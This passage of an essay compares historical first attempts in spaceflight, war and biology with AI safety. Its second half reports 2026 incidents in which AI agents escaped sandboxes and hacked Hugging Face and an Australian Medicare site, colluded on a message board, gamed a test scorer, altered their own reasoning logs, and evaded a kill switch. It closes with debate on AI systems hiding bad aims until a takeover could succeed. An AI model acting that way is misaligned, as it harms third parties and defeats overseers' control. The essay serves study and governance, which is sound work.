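NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission planned to last about 90 days. It was still working six years later, partly because it was designed to let controllers change its software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent new instructions to help the ageing batteries charge properly. The update accidentally overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. Controllers could have corrected the mistake with another update, but the lander could no longer receive one, and they never regained contact.

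The Viking lander had already done everything NASA had asked of it, so little was lost when a faulty software update disabled its radio link. Radio updates let engineers recover from most software errors, but not from one that cut off the radio itself. An independent receiver, or an automatic return to the old settings after a few days without contact, would have protected the lander from this kind of error. Designers of later spacecraft commonly included such safeguards.

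Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, never reached orbit around Mars. It left Earth in September 1992, and controllers lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to arrive. They had just told it to pressurise its fuel tanks before firing its main engine. An investigation panel concluded that a burst pipe was the most likely cause. During the cruise, small amounts of oxidiser had probably leaked past valves and collected in the cold pipes, where they met the fuel and exploded.

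Engineers had tested the hardware on the ground, and similar parts had worked well on satellites around the Earth. But those satellites pressurise their fuel systems soon after launch, so the valves don't have to keep the two chemicals apart for 11 months. The tests and the earlier flights were real evidence about the parts. They just weren't evidence about a wait that long. Nobody could confirm the panel's explanation either, because controllers had switched off the transmitter during the procedure to protect it, and so received no data from the last minutes. (Yudkowsky cites the loss of both spacecraft in his argument about AI.)

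NASA survived both losses. It flew copies of most of Mars Observer's instruments on later missions, starting with Mars Global Surveyor in 1996.

### How Apollo 11 became less of a first attempt

The Moon landing of July 1969 was also a first attempt, but NASA had already tested most of the steps on four crewed missions in the previous nine months. Apollo 7 tested the main spacecraft in Earth orbit, and Apollo 8 flew it around the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit. In May 1969, the crew of Apollo 10 took a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and returned to the main spacecraft. The only major new step for Apollo 11 was the final descent and take-off.

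At most points in the descent to the Moon, the Apollo astronauts could abort and return to orbit. This made the landing very different from the Trinity nuclear test, where nobody could have stopped the atmosphere from burning if it had ignited.

NASA also learned from failures in rehearsals. Eleven days before the launch, flight controllers were practising a landing when the computer displayed an alarm they didn't recognise. They called the landing off, but their instructors told them they could safely have continued. The controllers then listed which alarms required them to stop and which did not. During the real descent, the computer displayed the same kind of alarm several times, and they let the landing continue. If they had not seen it in rehearsal, they might well have abandoned a landing that was going safely.

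### France's plan for the next war

The French army also had a chance to learn before Germany invaded in May 1940, but its commanders made less use of it. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany, about a decade after the First World War, which had killed more than a million French soldiers. In the popular account, the generals prepared to fight that war again, and the Germans drove around the end of the forts.

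Military historians have largely corrected this story. France built the forts to hold the border with relatively few men and push any attack north into Belgium, where its best mobile troops would meet it. In designing them, France sensibly applied the lessons of the previous war. The forts did their job, and the Germans mostly avoided attacking them head-on.

The weak point in France's defences was the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills between the main forts and the Belgian plain. French commanders believed that a large army would need more than a week to get through it and cross the river Meuse, leaving time to send reinforcements. In 1938 a French general tested this in a map exercise and found that the Germans could reach the river in about 60 hours. His superiors thought the exercise was too pessimistic. When the Germans attacked, they reached the Meuse in under three days and crossed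 it on the fourth. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began.

A map exercise is very different from a real invasion, so the commanders had some reason to doubt the result. But it was their closest test of the assumption the rest of the plan depended on, and checking that assumption by moving a few more divisions would have taken few resources compared with building the forts.

### A quarantine that leaked

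NASA was much less careful about another danger of the Moon landing. In the 1960s some biologists thought there was a small chance that microbes lived on the Moon, and that astronauts might bring back something harmful to life on Earth. NASA built a laboratory in Houston, where it planned to isolate the crew and the rocks for about three weeks. It promised the public that the precautions would work.

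In a 2023 study of NASA's records, published in the journal *Isis*, the historian Dagomar Degroot found that officials had good reason to doubt this. The first problem came as soon as Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific. The capsule drew in outside air through a vent, and a diver opened the hatch so that the astronauts could put on protective suits and climb out into a raft. Any microbes in the cabin could have escaped into the ocean. Engineers had discussed lifting the sealed capsule onto the recovery ship with the crew inside, but this might have endangered the astronauts.

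The laboratory leaked as well. Workers handled the rocks through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets, but gloves tore and seals failed. Degroot counts 24 workers who had to go into quarantine after being exposed to lunar material. Scientists gave Moon dust to mice, fish, insects and plants, and found no sign of life in it. NASA ended the quarantine of astronauts after Apollo 14.

Officials may have been right that the danger was tiny, and they understandably put three astronauts they knew ahead of microbes that probably didn't exist. But contamination could have done far more harm, and NASA had reduced that risk much less than it claimed. Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked successful only because nobody had needed it. No disaster followed either the physicists' calculation in 1946 or NASA's quarantine in 1969, but the calculation was sound, while the quarantine would probably have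 failed if it had been needed.

### Biologists who paused

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut pieces of DNA from one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, telephoned him in 1971 and asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg could not rule this out, so he postponed the experiment.

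In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: those that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and those that used DNA from tumour viruses. Nobody had been hurt and no law required researchers to stop, but as far as anyone knows, they complied.

In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work, researchers would use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, which should die if they escaped through a torn glove, as Moon dust had in Houston. The group recommended that nobody do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into formal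 guidelines in 1976.

Researchers then tested the danger directly. In a high-security laboratory, they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into weakened bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules in stages from 1978 as such results came in.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to think the episode was an overreaction. In hindsight most of the experiments were safe, and the precautions delayed some of them. But in 1974 nobody had the evidence to show that the experiments were safe, and the pause itself lasted only about seven months. Other critics complained that the scientists had made the rules for their own work and had kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda.

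The pause also came at an easy time. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976. Getting everyone to stop might have been harder by 1977, when researchers were competing to be the first to copy the insulin gene and a team in San Francisco was found to have used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet approved.

### Mirror bacteria

Fifty years later, biologists tried to stop even earlier, before anyone had built the organism they feared, a mirror bacterium. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each.

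In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life, could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect and destroy mirror bacteria. Viruses that attack bacteria, and many of the tiny organisms that eat them, would have the same trouble. The bacteria might then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and oceans, where nobody could remove them.

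A mirror bacterium might not starve, even though most food has the wrong handedness for it. The scientists wrote in a technical report that some nutrients have no handedness, and that ordinary bacteria can already live on them. Engineers could also give a mirror bacterium the ability to digest normal sugars. It is uncertain how well one would grow in a human body, and parts of the immune system might still work against it.

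The scientists thought that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not pay for the work. Some of them were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

So far the warning has led mainly to meetings and recommendations. Researchers discussed it at an anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025 and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June. A UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, but its recommendation does not bind any government. There is wide agreement that no one should make a complete mirror cell, but less agreement about where research toward one should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules may make good medicines, since the body breaks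 them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to make proteins, would help manufacture them, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a living mirror bacterium.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Theory | Closest test beforehand | Stages | Willingness to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Strong, with worst-case assumptions | None | None | Compton said he would; the project never paused |
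| Castle Bravo | Good, but missed a reaction | Smaller bombs and other designs | Some | Testing continued |
| Mars Observer | Strong | Ground tests without the 11-month wait | Few | Low stakes beyond the mission |
| Apollo 11 landing | Strong | Four crewed flights and many simulations | Many | The crew could turn back |
| Lunar quarantine | Weak | Drills that revealed leaks | None | Launch went ahead |
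| Recombinant DNA | Weak at first | Animal tests in sealed laboratories | Many | Stopped for seven months |
| Mirror bacteria | Plausible but incomplete | Tests on mirror molecules | Many, up to the first living cell | Wide agreement so far |

These cases are famous, so they can't show how often first attempts succeed, but they are more useful for seeing what each kind of preparation can do. In the survival model described earlier, good theory and realistic tests lower the chance that a failure is terminal, but only if they cover the condition that causes the failure. For example, Mars Observer's engineers knew the chemistry of its fuel but hadn't considered how 11 months in space would affect it.

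Going in stages helped Apollo because each flight added one new danger to those crews had already faced, and left a way back. This approach would work less well for mirror bacteria. Biologists can safely study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, but the first experiment on a living mirror bacterium would need a container that never leaked. The lunar laboratory is poor evidence that people can build such a container to a deadline.

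People were also readier to stop when they had less to lose. The biologists who paused in 1974 and 2024 had other work to do, no large industry depended on them, and they were not racing an enemy. Compton believed he was racing Hitler, and NASA had a presidential deadline. The recombinant DNA researchers could expect their pause to end, because they could test whether the danger was real without running the full risk. Biologists may never find an equally safe way to test a mirror bacterium, and would then have to keep refusing to build one for as long as doing so remained possible.

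## What the early failures of AI systems have changed

AI companies test their most capable models in sealed computing environments called sandboxes, for much the same reason that NASA handled Moon rocks in sealed cabinets. In 2026 some of these sandboxes failed to contain the models inside them. In the best-documented case, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

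As far as anyone knows, the AI failures of 2026 hurt nobody, and engineers could repair most of the damage. That makes them the kind of failure that people learned from with boilers and aircraft, and the record is detailed enough to follow the 2026 failures through the same five steps.

### Two months of warnings

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. OpenAI trains and tests large numbers of agents at once, and those in the hacking test were supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, starts well before the break-in. In May, agents that lacked a file they needed began leaving notes for one another in a service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a security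 alert led staff to the agents' notes, but those on call advised that the test could continue.

The service crashed on 4 July, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July. The next day the two companies compared evidence and realised they were investigating the same attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also investigated, with help from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent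 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its staff had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet, much as engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had seen a valve stick open before Three Mile Island. According to OpenAI's report, in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was.

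### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June another OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending, got into non-public parts of an Australian website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The site had refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

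The breach did little harm, but reports of it were slow to reach the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, while searching billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

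| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare site |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in starts | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI connects it to its agents | 20 July (9 days later) | By 12 August (55 days) |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| Public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July (10 days) | 24 September (98 days) |

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Medicare breach, and another nine days passed inside the Australian government before the call to the prime minister's office.

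OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it is better to share partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the email.

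Everyone nearby knew when a steamboat exploded, but the victim of the Medicare breach didn't know about it for 12 weeks, and learned of it only from the company whose agent had caused it. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. To find them, it has been reviewing about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says the search goes back to November 2025. The number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks, so a rising count doesn't mean that agents are behaving worse. A small developer could not afford such a search, and might find no incidents even if its agents had caused some.

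Other companies learned from OpenAI's trouble. Anthropic, a rival whose agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, told the inquiry it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. It found no similar breaches of Australian government sites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI has also become faster at disclosing hacks. Kwon said real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours.

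### Why the agents attacked

The test that led to the Hugging Face attack has 898 tasks, each of which asks a model to exploit a weakness in software. They include 198 that no model has solved, at least some of which are impossible. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

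OpenAI had also trained its agents to keep trying. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. OpenAI's records included cases where the rewarded behaviour was cheating. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it and received full credit. During one of the training runs for the model that led the attack, agents increasingly probed parts of the system unrelated to their tasks.

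The two reports differ on why hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. METR believes OpenAI had never built this check.

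Hiding the solutions better would stop agents from stealing them, but it would do little about agents that already have the answers and are studying the scorer. Removing impossible tasks should help with both problems. OpenAI says it tries to fix broken training tasks but finds it hard to catch them all at such a large scale.

Investigators had evidence that crash investigators lack, because AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, in a text called a chain of thought. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included it. But in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had in places made the record show a different command from the one they had run. METR saw this only on a small scale, but investigators of boiler explosions never had this problem, since a boiler can't alter the evidence it leaves. METR also had so much text to analyse that it relied heavily on AI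 agents, which it described as often unreliable.

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's response. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of why two months of warnings failed to stop the tests.

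### The repairs, and another escape

After the break-in, OpenAI shut down the test and the model behind most of the attack, and paused some of its other training. It also expanded a system in which a second model reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to trouble. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

OpenAI says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company had already studied that incident closely, so this is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test. In June, an alarm did go off, but staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

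On 20 September, an agent in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot. The monitor caught it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, so detection had improved since July. But containment had failed again, and the kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months.

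OpenAI's repairs went further after the second failure. It had already closed many of its systems' connections to the internet after July, but had left some open for purposes such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then used AI agents to attack the services that were still connected, and that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. As with the Comet, the first repairs had missed problems that were found only after a second failure.

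OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. A system called Control Room can stop any research job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to the models until it is working again.

Training restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, when it also disclosed a flaw in widely used software (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). It plans to keep models offline until better safeguards justify more access. It has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve, and it can relax this rule because it set the rule itself.

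OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) cites it as an example of a model that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release it in October but that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Holding back a finished product costs money, so this is better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise. The cost was limited, though, because OpenAI was already selling an earlier version of Astra.

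### Rules, most of them voluntary

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited it when agreeing to give four outside groups access to its laboratories. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. It is uncertain whether such access would continue if it began to delay an important product.

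Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers, and a company can't withdraw from a law as it can from an accord. The European Union has more extensive powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models by demanding information, testing models itself and fining companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is unclear how far the Act would have applied.

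Australia's government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome, and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027. In the United States, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers from the company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and blames a culture that puts growth before safety, but no court has tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

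A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not volunteer, but it can also make the company more guarded. Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

### What the nuclear comparison is good for

Many proposals for AI rules copy institutions from older industries, especially nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often object that the two technologies are too different, because nuclear weapons are physical objects with one purpose, while AI is software with thousands of uses and its development is led by private companies rather than governments.

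Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It provides warnings about policies that would fail and concepts such as deterrence, and it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Her example of a warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one work she reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and AI agreements that freeze one country's lead are likely to be rejected for the same reason.

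That is a fair defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it makes the analogy very hard to refute, because differences between the two technologies count as lessons just as similarities do. Hatz also included only works that made recommendations for AI, so a study of nuclear history that found nothing to recommend would not be among the 43. To judge whether a borrowed institution would work, we still have to ask what made it work the first time and whether AI companies are in the same position.

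### Peer review

David Victor's proposal for an AI version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) starts from the fact that in AI, as in nuclear power, one company's accident can damage the whole industry. OpenAI's rivals have faced questions because of its troubles, and Anthropic had to answer some of them in Sydney.

AI companies, however, have more to lose from letting rivals in, because they sell to the same customers and their training methods are valuable secrets. American power companies mostly served separate areas, so a visiting engineer from another company rarely worked for a competitor. OpenAI removed some details even from METR's report to protect its intellectual property. Using outside evaluators, as OpenAI is now doing, avoids part of this problem.

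INPO was also backed by a government regulator that could close a plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. No American agency has a comparable routine power to stop a training run, so an AI version of INPO created today would lack the threat of a shutdown that made company boards listen.

### Independent investigation

The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious AI incidents. Investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

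The aviation model suits AI incidents fairly well because they are separate events that leave detailed records, and their causes are likely to recur at other companies that train models in similar ways. But an air accident investigator doesn't need the airline's permission, whereas METR was at OpenAI by invitation. METR wrote that while negotiating what to publish, it knew it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access would not have to consider this.

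AI also lacks a separation between investigation and blame. Security experts helping OpenAI worked for its lawyers, who also had to think about lawsuits. OpenAI's detailed public report lacks the legal protection that American air accident reports have, and other companies may conclude from California's suit that they should publish less. A law could protect what staff tell investigators while still allowing the company to be punished for what it did.

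Investigations also depend on somebody recognising an incident. Ortega, in a work that Hatz reviews, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. If OpenAI had listed contact between supposedly isolated agents as a reportable event, the decision on 27 June would have depended less on whoever was on call.

### Making developers prove safety

Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. The equivalent proposal for AI is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September escape, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards,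 because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

This would change what happens when evidence is missing. In the summer, OpenAI kept its tests running because nobody had shown that they were dangerous. If it had needed to show that they were safe, it would have had to stop in early July, when it found that agents had taken over an internal service.

A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence, though. Before July, OpenAI believed that its sandbox would isolate the agents, and it might well have written a persuasive safety case on that basis. De Havilland was similarly confident in the Comet's cabin after 18,000 cycles of testing. A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. OpenAI's reviewers are an internal safety group and a committee of its board. By contrast, Frances Kelsey, who kept thalidomide off the American market, worked for the government and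 had no stake in the drug's success.

### Why AI is both easier and harder to repair than a machine

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, while a carmaker with a faulty brake has to persuade millions of owners to bring in their cars. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all its work with the family of models behind most of the attack. But the shutdown was incomplete even within one company, and staff found another version still running six days later.

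Engineers can also replay an AI system's failure and change one thing at a time, whereas nobody could have rerun the Elba crash with different windows. OpenAI rebuilt the conditions of the attack and gave its models the instructions and controls used in its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100. The company ran these tests on its own models, so outsiders should repeat them.

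Separately wired houses can fail independently, but copies of a model share its faults, so a thousand copies are more like a single trial than a thousand. If each of 1,000 independent agents had a one-in-1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, about one would do so, and the chance of 700 doing so would be practically zero. OpenAI's agents were not independent, because they had similar training, many faced similarly impossible tasks, and once some had found a message board, others joined in.

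Replacing a faulty part may also not be enough to repair an AI system because a model, unlike a boiler, can learn from a failure. When OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, it removed the weakness that agents had used. But it had trained the internal model during the weeks when agents had a message board and unplanned internet access. Within days of the rebuild, agents had set up another message board in a new form. OpenAI thinks that rewards for similar behaviour in training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

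OpenAI could cut off access to its model, but some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. If someone later finds a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it or delete the old one. Hatz notes that this has no direct parallel in nuclear technology, where controls rely on scarce physical materials. Asbestos also stays in buildings after a government bans it, but nobody can copy it for free. Publishing weights does help people find faults, because independent researchers can look for them without a company's permission.

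Finally, AI systems change faster than laws. OpenAI was training under new restrictions 11 days after the September escape, while Australia may not introduce its AI safety law until 2027. Detailed rules about today's sandboxes could be out of date before they take effect. Britain's lifeboat table was similarly out of date for ships the size of the Titanic. A duty to tell victims about a break-in within a fixed number of hours would stay useful for longer, because it would apply to any model an AI company might build.

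## Whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones

OpenAI could repair its systems in 2026 because its agents had no way to stop the company. No AI system so far has been able to stop its developers from repairing it after a failure, even when the system had tried to escape. If developers ever build a system that could prevent people from switching it off, they will have to rely on lessons from systems that lacked that ability.

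### The first critical try

In a 2024 analysis, Joe Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first time people depend on an AI system's motives because it could disempower humanity if it tried. Before then, an attempt would fail, so humanity survives regardless of the system's motives.

Carlsmith warned against reading too much into the phrase "first critical try". Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try of a sort, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because this is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the real ones. He thought the worrying part was the separate claim that people can't practise this way with AI. He also pointed out that people may not know when the first critical try is happening.

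He distinguished four ways in which AI systems could become able to disempower humanity.

| Who could do it | What would have to go wrong | Prospects for avoiding the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | That system tries | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, though people could limit contact between systems and rely less on AI to guard AI |
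| Many systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Harder still, because limiting contact is not enough |
| Many systems acting separately over a long time | They all seek power, and people fail to correct the early cases | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to respond |

To stop a very capable AI hacker, people would probably need equally capable AI defenders. Together, those defenders might have power that no single system had. People's safety would then depend on the defenders having good motives or being unable to coordinate.

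Copies of a model may work together even when they are supposed to work alone. This has already happened with OpenAI agents that could not have threatened humanity. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how, before the attack on Hugging Face, some agents recruited others that had little of their budget left. One recruit weighed the request and concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". The recruits accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to help the group.

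In the third case, the systems don't need to communicate. A war or natural disaster could improve the chances of many systems at once, or one system's visible attempt could prompt others to join in.

### Why a safe experiment may mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects humanity to fail the first critical try. In a May 2026 essay, he explained why he doesn't think experience with weaker systems will prevent this.

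People can learn only from experiments they survive, so they have to experiment on AI systems that could not take over. A system with the wrong aims that reasons well can work out that an attempt would fail, so it may behave well and wait. Testers can't easily tell it apart from a system with the right aims. Once a system could take over, it is in a situation that people have not tested.

Yudkowsky compared relying on lessons from weaker AI systems to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. The borrower may be no smarter the second time, but can tell when stealing is worthwhile.

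An AI system's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability grows steadily. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system with the wrong aims gains 1 if it takes over, loses 1 if it tries and fails, and gets 0 if it waits. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is p − (1 − p), so it tries only when p is above 50 percent. Now suppose that p rises over five generations from 1 percent to 10, 30, 45 and then 60. The first four generations behave perfectly, and anyone extrapolating from that record would expect the same of the fifth, which would instead try to take over.

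Yudkowsky thought earlier experience had some value, and that the Mars Observer spacecraft would have failed much sooner without it. But in his historical examples, which also include the Viking 1 lander and the Maginot Line, capable people had relevant experience and it wasn't enough. He expected AI to be harder because developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space, and because the step from a testable system to a superintelligence would be much larger than the step from a test chamber to space.

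He also considered whether several superintelligent systems might restrain one another. He called this a plan for surviving the critical try, not a way of avoiding it, since people would still have only one chance to find out whether it worked.

His examples show that good preparation can fail, but he chose them because the preparation failed. Apollo 11 was also a first attempt, and it succeeded in landing people on the Moon.

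### Whether earlier systems teach enough

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had replied to an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expected people to learn a lot from those experiments and failures.

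Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggested that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. In the invented example, some systems would misjudge their chances. If thousands of copies each make a slightly different estimate, a few may try when p is only 10 or 30 percent, and developers can catch and study them. The attack on Hugging Face partly fits this picture, because the agents broke into another company and it soon noticed them. But they were trying to find out about a test, so catching them doesn't show that developers would also catch a system trying to take over.

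In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky explicitly rejected the claim that earlier systems teach nothing. One of his defenders compared the argument to asking whether a painter will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, which can't be answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money. Another commenter agreed that the dispute was about how much would carry over, but objected that the essay gave no way to settle it. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to the optimists.

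How many lessons must carry over depends on how much a stronger system's safety relies on each one. Suppose developers repair 20 faults in weaker systems, and a stronger system is safe only if every repair still works. If each repair independently has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all 20 do is 36 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it falls to 12 percent. Someone could therefore expect nine in ten lessons to carry over and still think the stronger system will probably be unsafe.

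The estimate is much more hopeful in the opposite arrangement, where any one of five safeguards would stop a takeover. If each has only a 50 percent chance of working on the stronger system, the chance that all five fail is about 3 percent. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic, since a system that can defeat one may have the skills to defeat the rest.

Some other replies questioned how bad a failure would be. One commenter thought this depends largely on whether an AI system with the wrong aims would plan to seize power. If it merely cheated on tests or applied its instructions badly in new situations, people could survive its mistakes and correct them. Others noted that a war gives both sides only one chance, and that Germany's 1940 plan worked. An AI system attempting a takeover would also be trying it for the first time. But if it failed, a later system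 might try again.

Passing the first critical try would not end the danger either, because developers could then build something more powerful. A commenter pointed out that the risk would have to fall quickly from one try to the next. If it were 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of surviving N tries would be 1/(N + 1). That chance would be 10 percent after nine tries and would keep falling towards zero, even though each try is safer than the last. If the risks were 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival would never drop below 50 percent.

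### The case that no such moment need come

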